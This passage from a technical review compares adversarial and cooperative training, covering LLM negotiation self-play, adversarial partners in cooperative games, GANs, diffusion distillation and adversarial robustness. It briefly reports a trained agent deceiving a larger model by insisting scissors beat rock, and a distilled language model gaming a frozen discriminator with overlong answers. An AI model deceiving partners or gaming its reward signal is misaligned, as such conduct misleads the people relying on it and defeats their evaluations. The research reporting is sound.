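| Full cooperation | Human | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Self-interest | Own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Self-interest | Human | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Cooperative scores add both players' points, so they are about twice as high. The best possible average in self-play is 15 under cooperation and 7.5 under self-interest, and the models reached 81 and 77 per cent of these maximums, respectively. On this measure the two incentives worked about equally well, and under both, the gains carried over to games with people.

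The models mostly learned how to complete the game. Before training, 6.8 per cent of self-play games ended in a valid deal. After ten rounds, 91 per cent did in the cooperative version and 96 per cent in the self-interested one. In self-interested games with people, further training made no difference to the score when the players reached a deal. The models also invented items and contradicted themselves less often, but they still missed many better deals. They had little reason to bargain well, because reaching any deal was such a large improvement.

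The cooperative model showed some signs of developing private conventions. It reached a deal in 91 per cent of games with its copy but only 64 per cent with people, and its score with people began to fall before the tenth round. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the problem to become serious. They also suggest that a language model may behave a little like a varied population of partners because it has learned from the writing of many people.

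Training GPT-3.5 on just 300 human games raised its self-interested score with people from 0.7 to 4.8, close to the 4.9 it reached after ten rounds of self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after the training on human games raised the score to 5.7, but it slipped to 5.5 after a third.

Training under strict competition failed. The model learned to reach deals with its own copy, but over 100 games per round against GPT-4 it showed no significant improvement, and in preliminary tests about 95 per cent of its games with people ended without a deal. It had developed an odd habit of listing the items that the other player should receive. When both copies do this, their lists still add up and the deal is valid, but the lists clash when the other player doesn't share the habit.

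Part of the explanation is that talk has no value between rational players in a two-player zero-sum game. Any message that helps the listener hurts the speaker, so the speaker has no reason to send it and the listener has no reason to believe it. Players can learn little from a negotiation game when talking isn't useful.

The scoring rules make this worse. Under strict competition, a player who claims every item can never lose. They reach a deal only if the other player claims nothing, which gives the first player all the points. Otherwise both score zero. Claiming everything is therefore the minimax strategy, and two players who use it never reach a deal. Self-play could not have found this strategy, because the training procedure threw away every game without a deal.

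Positive scores were also rare. If 6.8 per cent of 500 games end in a deal, there are 34 deals. Under self-interest, both players can score in each deal, but under strict competition only one can, which leaves at most 34 records with a positive reward. The researchers therefore loosened the filter to include deals in which both players scored zero. The strict version thus changed the training data as well as the incentive, and its test used a different opponent, so the clean comparison is between cooperation and self-interest. The strict result is better read as a failure of this method on this game than as evidence against rivalry in language tasks generally.

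The experiment dates from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. The open models that the researchers tried, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored too rarely for training to start. Without any training, GPT-4 averaged 8.8 under cooperation and 4.3 under self-interest, so a stronger model would have much of the initial gain before training began. Later work has tended to vary factors other than incentives. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), for instance, trains language models on adversarial negotiation over five kinds of resource, but it compares self-play algorithms rather than incentives.

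### Self-interest when no deal is needed

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) is a closer counterpart, though it has no zero-sum version and its main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, is small. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1, and each learns the other's value only from what the other claims. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

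The best joint plan is to tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Agents trained with reinforcement learning on their own rewards reached the greedy outcome and averaged exactly 27.5. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9. But when the two kinds of agent met, the cooperative one averaged 17.5 and the greedy one 50.6. The cooperative agent had never faced a partner that would take advantage of it and had no defence against one.

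Different rules probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and that of Liao and colleagues, whose self-interested models improved with people. In their game, an unreasonable demand leaves both players with nothing, while in Trust-and-Split it still earns half the coins. GPT-3.5 also began with so many failed deals that better compliance alone could raise its score, however it treated the other player.

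Piche and colleagues tried to train an agent that cooperates without being easy to exploit. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the usual training signal. The term reinforces actions that also help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. The agent learns to return good treatment and punish greed. It averaged 41.6 when paired with a copy of itself, and 26.2 against a greedy agent, which got 30.0. It gave up some of the cooperative reward in exchange for protection, and two of its eight training runs still ended in greed.

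The researchers also trained a new agent against a frozen opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to think only briefly, the new agent learned to take most of the reward, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock when the players' rock-paper-scissors hands decided who valued the coins more. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, the most profitable strategy it could learn was cooperation. An adversary was useful as a test even in a partly cooperative game, although this one was rewarded for its own gain and not for the other player's loss.

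### Adversaries that wreck the shared goal

In a fully cooperative task, rewarding one agent for another's failure creates an obvious problem. The easiest way to make a partner fail is to stop helping, or to get in the way. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary also destroys its own reward in the underlying game. Their illustration is a small game with payoffs like these, which both players receive:

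| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary who wants the learner to score badly always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Practice with both C and D would be useful, since a real partner might play either.

One simple change is to reward the attacker for its own gain, as in Trust-and-Split. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains exploiters this way in games where the players' interests partly conflict. But in a common-payoff game, the attacker's gain is also the learner's, so the attacker becomes an ordinary partner that avoids the learner's weaknesses.

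Lauffer and colleagues keep the adversary's hostile goal but require its strategy to be the best reply to at least one strategy that a partner could use. The rule excludes E because nobody who wants a good score would play it. C is allowed because it is the best reply to A, and D because it is the best reply to B. If the learner always plays A, the adversary now answers with D, and the learner can respond by playing B more often. The process settles when the learner plays A and B half the time each, which earns 0.5 against either C or D.

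The restriction changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because whatever hurts the opponent most is already the best reply. That may be why researchers gave little attention to self-sabotage while most adversarial training took place in zero-sum games.

Checking every possible partner is impossible in a larger game, so the method, Rational Policy Gradient, works indirectly. The adversary trains only to earn the shared reward, but it practises with a partner called a manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its play would change the adversary's next training step, then adjusts that play to steer the adversary towards habits that are sensible with the manipulator but bad with the learner. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. They also have the adversary practise a little with the learner, so that the manipulator can't succeed merely by leaving the adversary in unfamiliar situations.

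Used as a test, the method found a real weakness in an Overcooked agent. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the method's adversary. It had come to expect the two cooks to pass each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move. Going anticlockwise is reasonable, and another cook might well do it. An unrestricted adversary just sabotages the kitchen, which reveals nothing about the agent.

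The method also changes what researchers conclude about variety. Some earlier algorithms try to produce different strategies by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with everyone else. In the cramped kitchen, one such algorithm produced agents that scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with others. The second score was low because the agents stood in front of the plates to block any partner they didn't recognise, not because they had incompatible ways of cooking. With the restriction added, they scored 240 in both cases, so there was very little real variety to find in this kitchen.

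The clearest numbers on training come from a game in which two agents collect coloured coins and score when their colours match. A self-play agent averaged 0.98 in training but 0.16 under an attack that searches for partners with whom it fails but another agent would succeed. An agent trained against a restricted adversary of the same kind averaged 0.93 in training and 0.84 under attack. That agent had already trained against this kind of attack, but one trained with a different restricted adversary still scored 0.72. The unrestricted versions of these two training methods reached only 0.13 and zero in training, because their adversaries sabotaged the game.

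The version that trains varied partners was less consistent. It cooperated almost perfectly with every partner in the onion-passing kitchen, but in the coin game its score fell from 0.98 to 0.25 under the same attack. It also took about six times as long to train as self-play, so some of its advantage in the kitchens may come from the extra computation. There is no proof that the method always produces rational adversaries, and the Hanabi tests used only three or four colours. The tests also don't show how well the agents would cooperate with people, because all the partners were other trained agents.

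## When does an opponent help a model generate images, sound or text?

The rules of a game score every outcome, but nobody can write down a formula for how realistic a photograph looks. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, instead trains a second network to tell real samples from generated ones and uses its output to score the generator. The advantage is large when the only alternative is a crude measure of error, but much smaller when a good measure already exists, as it does for text.

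### What the discriminator measures

The generator G turns random noise into samples. The discriminator D gives each sample a probability of being real. The two networks play for

min over G of max over D of [ average over real x of log D(x) + average over generated x of log(1 − D(x)) ]

The discriminator tries to raise the quantity in brackets, and the generator tries to lower it.

To find the best discriminator against a given generator, consider a single possible sample x. Write p_data for its probability in the data and p_gen for its probability under the generator. It contributes p_data log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to the total. The slope of this expression with respect to D is p_data/D − p_gen/(1 − D), which is zero when

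D = p_data / (p_data + p_gen)

Putting this back into the brackets gives −log 4 + 2 JS, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the data and the generator's output:

JS = ½ KL(p_data, m) + ½ KL(p_gen, m)

Here m is the average of the two distributions, and KL(p, m) is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.693, when they have no samples in common. A generator trained against a perfect discriminator therefore minimises a distance between its output and the data.

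Suppose there are only two possible samples, A and B. The data contains A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the generator produces each half the time. The best discriminator gives A a probability of being real of 0.8/1.3 = 0.615, and B a probability of 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The quantity in brackets is then −1.285. Adding log 4, which is 1.386, and halving the result gives a divergence of about 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The discriminator's scores push the generator to produce A more often, even though the generator never receives the true proportions.

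### Blurred averages

The simplest alternative is to compare a generated image with a real one pixel by pixel and penalise the squared difference. But many tasks have more than one right answer. Suppose that a pixel at the edge of an object is black (0) in half of the plausible images and white (1) in the other half. A model that always guesses black has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that always guesses mid-grey has an error of only 0.25, even though grey is never right. Training on squared error therefore produces grey, which looks like blur over a whole image.

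A discriminator handles this case well. Grey pixels never occur in the data at that position, so p_data is zero for grey and the best discriminator gives it a zero probability of being real. Black and white both occur there, so both get a probability above zero. The generator only has to produce something that could have come from the data, rather than match a particular image.

### Why GANs are hard to train, and why diffusion replaced them

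The derivation assumes that the discriminator is always up to date. If it stands still while the generator replies to it, the generator does badly. In the two-sample case, the best reply to a discriminator that prefers A is to produce nothing but A. The discriminator then adjusts and the generator should switch to B:

| Generator's output | D for A | D for B | Generator's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
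| A and B equally | 0.615 | 0.286 | Always A |
| Always A | 0.444 | 1 | Always B |
| Always B | 1 | 0.167 | Always A |
| A 80%, B 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything |

Each of the middle rows is a case of mode collapse, and moving between them is the same cycling as in rock-paper-scissors. Real GANs take small steps rather than full best replies, but the problem remains. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) studies it in a GAN with two parameters. The data is always the number 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator's score is ψ times its input. With suitable units, training moves θ at the rate −ψ and ψ at the rate θ. The squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ψ², then changes at the rate 2θ(−ψ) + 2ψθ = 0, so the two networks circle the equilibrium without getting any closer. If both networks update together in steps of 0.1, each step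 multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. After 100 steps they are 64 per cent further from the equilibrium than at the start.

A second difficulty arises when the discriminator is too good. If it can separate real from generated samples perfectly, small changes to the generator don't change the discriminator's output. Suppose D is 0.01 for a generated image. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. The two rewards no longer sum to zero, but each network still gains from the other's mistakes.

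Researchers usually measure progress by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. They pass real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and compare the statistics of the resulting features. For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so a generator with too little variety scores badly even if its average is right. Nowinowski and Krawiec penalise the generator for drifting from a running average of its past versions, which turns the circle in their small model into an inward spiral. On a collection of face photographs, this improved the FID of an existing design, ProjectedGAN, from 3.90 to 3.15.

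By then diffusion models had replaced GANs for most image generation. A diffusion model learns to predict a clean image from a copy with random noise added, and training minimizes the squared error of its predictions. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, give three reasons for the change: training is stable because it is a regression with no opponent, the models cover the variety of the data without severe mode collapse, and users can control them flexibly.

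*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (Zheng and Yang, 2025) collects figures that show the difference in coverage on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. Precision estimates how much of a model's output lies near real images, and recall estimates how much of the real data lies near the output. BigGAN-deep, a GAN, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.48, while ADM, a diffusion model, had 0.74 and 0.63. ADM's individual images were slightly less convincing, but it missed much less of the data. Another GAN, StyleGAN-XL, had a better FID than EDM, a leading diffusion model (1.51 against 2.64), and needed only one pass through its network, compared with EDM's 79.

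### Where the adversary survives

Those passes are the main weakness of diffusion. The original sampler used 1,000 of them, and later ones still need tens. Running the same model for only one pass brings back the blur. Pure noise contains no information about which image to produce, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all images that fit the prompt. This matters less with many passes, because each one makes a small correction and the partly formed image determines what later passes should add.

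Distillation trains a student model to do in one or a few passes what its teacher does in many. The teacher turns each noise input into one definite image, so the student has a specific target rather than an average. But Mao and colleagues point out that pixel error can penalize a slight shift of an object as heavily as a change in the scene's structure. Many distillation methods have therefore added a discriminator. The survey by Mao and colleagues describes adversarial methods for images, image restoration and video, including one that scales adversarial training to a one-pass video generator.

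Mao and colleagues reproduce scores for four fast versions of SDXL, a text-to-image model, on 10,000 prompts. All except LCM use a discriminator. Patch FID applies FID to crops of the image, which makes it more sensitive to fine detail.

| Method | FID, one pass | FID, four passes | Patch FID, one pass | Patch FID, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM (no discriminator) | 81.62 | 22.16 | 154.40 | 33.92 |
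| SDXL-Turbo | 24.57 | 23.19 | 23.94 | 23.27 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 23.92 | 24.46 | 31.65 | 24.56 |
| DMD2 | 19.01 | 19.32 | 26.98 | 20.86 |

SDXL scored 19.36 with 100 passes. With one pass, the adversarial methods do far better than LCM. With four, LCM has a better FID than two of them and is behind mainly on detail. This fits the averaging argument, because the opponent is most useful when each pass has to do the most. But the methods differ in many other respects, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the discriminator.

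Score identity distillation, or SiD, allows a closer comparison because its inventors later added an adversarial loss to the same method. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both versions. The adversarial loss improved the one-pass FID from 2.03 to 1.52 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and from 3.35 to 2.23 on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels with the same batch size. On a set of animal faces, the adversarial version was better (1.35 against 1.63) after processing about a third as many images. The discriminator therefore gave a strong existing method a useful improvement, but it also brought in new information. SiD alone learns what real images look like only through the teacher, whereas a discriminator learns from the images themselves and can correct the teacher's errors.

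Adversarial training is also still used for components that restore detail from a compressed signal. Stable Diffusion and many similar systems run diffusion on a small grid instead of on pixels. An autoencoder compresses images into this grid, and its decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. In 2021, Patrick Esser and colleagues added a discriminator to the training of such an autoencoder to keep textures sharp under heavy compression, and the same technique was later used in latent diffusion models. Images from diffusion models described as non-adversarial have therefore often passed through an adversarially trained decoder.

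Speech synthesis has a similar step, in which a network called a vocoder turns a coarse description of the sound's frequencies into a waveform. Many waveforms fit the same description, so averaging them would muffle the sound. HiFi-GAN, which Jungil Kong and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains its vocoder against two sets of discriminators, one of which checks the waveform at regular intervals for errors in its periodic patterns. Listeners rated its speech 4.36 out of 5, against 4.45 for real recordings. In a separate test on a smaller version, removing only the interval-based discriminators lowered the rating from 4.10 to 2.28, which is unusually direct evidence that a well-chosen opponent improved the result.

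### An adversary with nothing else

Most fast image models combine a discriminator with some form of imitation. Zheng and Yang asked whether the imitation was needed. They suspected it limited the student, because a network that generates an image in one pass may have to solve the problem differently from one that takes several.

To test this, they trained one model with a single pass and others with two to ten passes, all from the same diffusion model and with only an adversarial loss. The multi-pass models scored about equally well against real images, but the more passes a model had, the further its images were from the one-pass model's. Even for the two-pass model, the FID between the two sets of images was 1.78. Evidently, two models could be equally good without producing the same images from the same noise, so forcing one to copy the other might make it worse.

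They then used a pretrained EDM diffusion model as the generator of a GAN and dropped the imitation loss. On CIFAR-10, the one-pass model reached an FID of 3.62 after training on 0.2 million images and 1.66 after 5 million. EDM scores 1.98 with 35 passes. Next they froze the convolutional layers, which hold about 86 per cent of the parameters, so adversarial training could change only the rest. The score at 5 million images improved to 1.54, but at 0.2 million it was slightly worse, at 4.12. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the version with frozen layers reached 1.16.

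Zheng and Yang's training with a discriminator used only 200,000 images, whereas they give typical figures for CIFAR-10 of 100 million for training a GAN from scratch and 200 million for EDM. That is far too few to learn what the images look like. They conclude that diffusion training had already given the network the ability to generate, and that the discriminator only had to teach it to do so in one pass. If this were wrong, freezing most of the network should have ruined the result. A distillation method based on imitation performed poorly with the same freezing.

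Adding an imitation loss to the adversarial one also brought little benefit. It slowed early training and nearly doubled the compute required. The final score was slightly better than the fully trainable model's but no better than the frozen model's.

The choice of opponent mattered a great deal. Zheng and Yang tried five discriminators, and two made training collapse. The other three gave scores of 4.04, 3.49 and 2.21 before further tuning. They attribute the failures to discriminators that were too strict or too weak. Freezing most of the weights in both the generator and the discriminator made training stable, with little mode collapse, and the ImageNet model's recall of 0.60 was close to ADM's 0.63. This also fits the idea that the variety came from diffusion and adversarial training mostly preserved it.

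The experiments stop at 64 by 64 pixels, so they don't show that an adversarial loss alone would work for large images from detailed prompts. The best discriminators also used networks trained on ImageNet, as FID does, so the test was not fully independent of the training. This can affect the scores. Nowinowski and Krawiec also measured ProjectedGAN, which uses the same kind of discriminator, with a version of FID based on an untrained network. Their change improved the usual FID by about a fifth but the alternative from 79.3 to 14.1, so the usual FID missed most of the improvement.

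### One-step generation without an opponent

A discriminator mainly provides a way to compare two collections of images, and several methods from 2026 replace it with a comparison that isn't trained against the generator.

Embedding loss, which Ying and colleagues propose, passes real and generated images through four small networks with random, frozen weights. It then compares the two sets of outputs with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. With k(x, y) as a measure of how similar two outputs are, the squared discrepancy is

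average k(real, real′) + average k(generated, generated′) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

Training minimizes this quantity. Because the last term is subtracted, this makes generated images more similar to real ones. It also makes them less similar to each other, which lowers the middle term and discourages mode collapse. Nothing in the comparison is trained, so the generator doesn't face a changing opponent. Using more varied random networks helps. On CIFAR-10, FID improved from 4.45 with one type of network and one type of starting weights to 3.95 with four of each.

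They use ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels to compare three losses that researchers have added to DMD, a family of distillation methods. Each model generates an image in one pass.

| Added loss | FID | Batch size | Images processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the teacher's images | 2.62 | 336 | 117.6 million |
| Embedding loss | 2.25 | 16 | 3.2 million |
| Adversarial loss (DMD2) | 1.51 | 280 | 56 million |

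The adversarial version clearly has the best score, but it processed more than 17 times as many images as the embedding version, which ran on a single consumer graphics card. Embedding loss is therefore a good choice for someone with little hardware, and the table doesn't show which version would score better with equal resources. Ying and colleagues also report lower scores on CIFAR-10, 1.475 without class labels and 1.380 with them. They got these by adding embedding loss to an adversarial variant of SiD, so the scores aren't evidence that methods without an opponent do better.

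Flow-map methods learn the total displacement over a whole interval, so a single prediction can cover the distance from noise to image. A diffusion model instead predicts the direction in which to move at one moment, and a sampler adds up many such moves. Improved MeanFlow, one of the best-known flow-map methods, learns the average velocity over the interval and multiplies it by the interval's length. Its largest model has a one-pass FID of 1.72 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels in Mao and colleagues' survey, and 1.82 in a later table in *Amortized Moment Matching for Visual Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

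Liu and colleagues take an existing model that generates images in one or many passes and train it to generate good images in one pass by matching the mean and covariance of image features. An earlier method, FD-loss, calculates these statistics directly from a large collection of images. Their method, amortized moment matching, trains extra networks to predict the statistics, which lets them depend on the prompt. It then trains the generator to close the gap between the statistics for real and generated features.

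Amortized moment matching is an intermediate case. As in a GAN, two learners take turns to update, and one guides the other. But the extra networks are trained to describe both kinds of image accurately, with no reward for making the generator do badly, so they guide it without opposing it. They also seem to help training converge. When the starting model had had little training, FD-loss diverged, whereas amortized moment matching still converged.

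The results for one-pass generation on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels include a second Fréchet-distance score, FDr⁶, scaled so that real images get 1. pMF-H is a flow-map model that works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder.

| Images | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Improved MeanFlow, largest model | 1.82 | 8.39 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 |
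| pMF-H with amortized moment matching | 0.85 | 1.75 |

FD-loss has the best FID, and amortized moment matching has the best FDr⁶. Both methods train on the Inception features used to compute FID, and they have learned to score better on it than real photographs do, so neither FID means much. FDr⁶ is more believable because real images still score best on it. The comparison includes no adversarial model, so it can't show that adversarial training does worse.

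Liu and colleagues report GenEval scores for one-pass versions of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a text-to-image model that normally uses four passes. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. DMD2, the adversarial method, scored 0.804, FD-loss scored 0.802 and amortized moment matching scored 0.846, while the four-pass original scored 0.794. This is the best direct evidence that a method without an opponent can now beat an adversarial one. However, GenEval measures how well images follow instructions, and the comparison gives no human-preference score for DMD2, so the adversarial images may still look better.

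With four passes, even plain regression may be enough. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has the student take a step, queries the teacher at points along it, and trains the student's single prediction to match the teacher's predictions. The method uses no discriminator and no extra network to track the student's output. It quickly improved an image model, but a video model's quality fluctuated during training, probably because the teacher's direction changes more within each step. The researchers add a small network to absorb these changes and discard it after training. They also push the student away from deliberately weaker predictions by the same teacher. They report that the full method beats other four-pass methods on two image benchmarks and is competitive on video but not ahead.

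No single method is best in every setting. Zheng and Yang's adversarial model has the best one-pass ImageNet score at 64 by 64 pixels among those listed in their paper and in Ying and colleagues' paper. For larger images, the strongest recent results come from methods that match features without an opponent, and regression has become competitive for four-pass generation. An engineer starting today has good reason to try feature matching or regression first, since both avoid the instability of a GAN. However, amortized moment matching can't yet train a generator from scratch. Like the recent adversarial methods, it relies on a model that has already learned to generate by regression.

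### Why text is different

Neither reason for using a discriminator applies to text. The generator of an image GAN learns from the slope of the discriminator's score. If making a pixel slightly brighter would make the image more convincing, the generator does so. Words can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model produces a probability for each possible token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the pick unchanged, so the discriminator's slope can't pass through this choice to the generator.

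A common workaround uses the discriminator's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The generator writes a complete sentence and receives one score, and training then makes every word choice in that sentence slightly more or less likely. This works in principle, but a single score gives little information about which word was wrong, and the gradient estimates are very noisy.

Meanwhile, ordinary training already has an exact measure. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so

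log p(sentence) = sum over positions t of log p(token t, given tokens 1 to t − 1)

The model calculates every term of the likelihood directly, because it assigns a probability to each token in a finite vocabulary. Training to maximise this likelihood doesn't cause blur either, because it averages probabilities rather than words. If "cat" and "dog" are equally good continuations, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half, and sampling produces one word or the other rather than a blend.

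Likelihood also penalises missing variety more severely. In the earlier case, the data contains A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. A generator that always produces A has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.075 from the data, but its likelihood loss is infinite because it gives B no probability. Minimising that loss leads to the correct probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without cycling.

### Text GANs and a cooperative alternative

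Researchers still tried to build text GANs in the late 2010s. They argued mainly that likelihood training only has the model continue human-written text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, so early mistakes could lead to worse ones. A discriminator scores text the model has written itself. Several papers reported that text GANs produced better sentences than likelihood training did.

*Language GANs Falling Short*, by Massimo Caccia and colleagues (2018), found a flaw in those comparisons. A language model's temperature setting controls how strongly it favours its most probable tokens, and lowering it makes the text more fluent but less varied. The text GANs had lost variety during training, yet the earlier papers compared their quality with that of likelihood-trained models at the standard temperature. Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of every model and plotted quality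 against diversity. At equal diversity, the likelihood-trained models produced better text than the GANs. The apparent benefit of adversarial training was largely a trade of variety for quality, which lowering a likelihood-trained model's temperature also achieves.

*CoT: Cooperative Training for Generative Modeling of Discrete Data*, by Sidi Lu and colleagues (2018), compares adversaries with partners more directly. It replaces the discriminator with a mediator M, a second language model that learns to predict an equal mixture of real and generated text. The generator learns to bring its own distribution closer to the mediator's. One expression covers what both of them maximise:

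average over real x of log M(x) + average over generated x of [ log M(x) − log G(x) ]

where G(x) is the generator's probability for x. The first average doesn't depend on the generator, and log G(x) doesn't depend on the mediator, so each can treat the whole expression as its own reward. In the terms used for games, this is a common-payoff game. For a given generator, the best mediator is exactly the average of the two distributions, or 0.65 and 0.35 in the two-sample case. The expression then equals −2 JS minus a constant that depends only on the data. The partners therefore minimise the same Jensen-Shannon divergence as a GAN does, and the value in this case is again 0.051.

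Lu and colleagues reported better quality and diversity than most earlier methods, including adversarial ones, and their generator didn't need preliminary likelihood training. This shows that opposition isn't necessary for reaching the GAN's goal. It is weaker evidence that opposition caused the adversarial methods' worse results, because the mediator also gives more detailed feedback. It scores every possible next token, while a discriminator typically gives one score per sentence. The cooperative version also requires a generator that can compute the probability of its own output. Language models can do this, but they can also be trained with ordinary likelihood training, which is simpler. Large language models went on to use likelihood for their basic training rather than cooperative or adversarial schemes.

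### Adversarial distillation of language models

Researchers have since used discriminators for text again, in a narrower role. In November 2025, Tianzhu Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced generative adversarial distillation, which trains a small language model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) whose internal probabilities are secret. The student answers prompts, and a discriminator learns to tell its answers from the teacher's. Reinforcement learning then trains the student, using the discriminator's score as the reward.

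The usual method in this situation is to train the student on the teacher's answers by likelihood. Ye and colleagues found that the adversarial method consistently did better. Their 14-billion-parameter student, from the Qwen2.5 family, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat responses. When they froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it by writing excessively long answers. Continuing to update the discriminator prevented this. The generator in the two-sample case goes wrong for the same reason when its discriminator is fixed.

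The result changes the verdict on text only for fine-tuning, because both the student and the discriminator began as language models already trained with likelihood, much as Zheng and Yang's generator had already been trained with diffusion. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the opponent, since the adversarial student trained on its own answers and the likelihood-trained student trained only on the teacher's. The natural control is to train a student on its own answers without a discriminator, using the teacher's probabilities, if they are available, to score each token.

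## What does training on worst-case inputs gain and cost?

A discriminator is most useful when nobody has a good measure of error. Image classification has one, because every training photograph comes with a correct label. But a network that labels almost every photograph correctly can fail on nearly all of them once someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Training on such worst-case inputs is one of the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks. It takes extra compute and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, though in some settings that accuracy rises.

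### The search and the update

The minimax objective of Mądry and colleagues minimises the average loss when the attacker makes the most harmful change allowed to each input. For images, the attacker usually may not change any pixel by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, ε is usually 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Attacks on language models change words, and there is no equally obvious way to measure the size of those changes.

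Nobody can find the most harmful alteration exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random alteration within the limit. At each step, it computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then moves the pixel a fixed amount in that direction. Any pixel that passes the limit is moved back to it. With a limit of 8, a pixel originally at 100 stays between 92 and 108 however many steps the search takes. After seven steps of size 2, the network's weights are adjusted to reduce the loss on the altered images. The search is run again for the next batch of images.

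The search could miss the worst alteration, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and another search of the same kind seems unlikely to do much better. A search that takes a single large step is too weak for training. Networks trained on one-step alterations learned to handle the narrow set of images that this search produces but had no resistance to the longer search. The network also has to be large enough, because small ones trained against the longer search gave every image the same label.

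Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that a search of K steps multiplies the compute by about K + 1. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training with a ten-step search takes nine times the compute of ordinary training, rather than eleven, probably because a search step doesn't need gradients for the weights.

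Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid nearly all of this cost. One backward pass can supply both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels, so their method updates the two together. It uses each batch several times in a row, which lets the alteration build up, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. They compared three ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10:

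| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Seven-step search | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |
| "Free" method, each batch used eight times | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |

The runs in the first and last rows took almost the same time, so extra compute can't explain the gain in robustness. Ordinary accuracy still falls by nine points when the compute is the same.

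The resistance applies mainly to the kind of alteration used in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network kept its accuracy up to the ε it had trained on, but accuracy fell sharply soon beyond it. Randomised smoothing instead trains on random noise, with no opponent, and classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies. It comes with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. The guarantee was weak on large photographs, though. Shafahi and colleagues cite a result of 12 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, for a limit roughly equivalent to changing each pixel by 2.

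### Why ordinary accuracy falls

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the loss of accuracy with a simple model. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct class 95 per cent of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each of the many weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 or slightly below zero for class −1.

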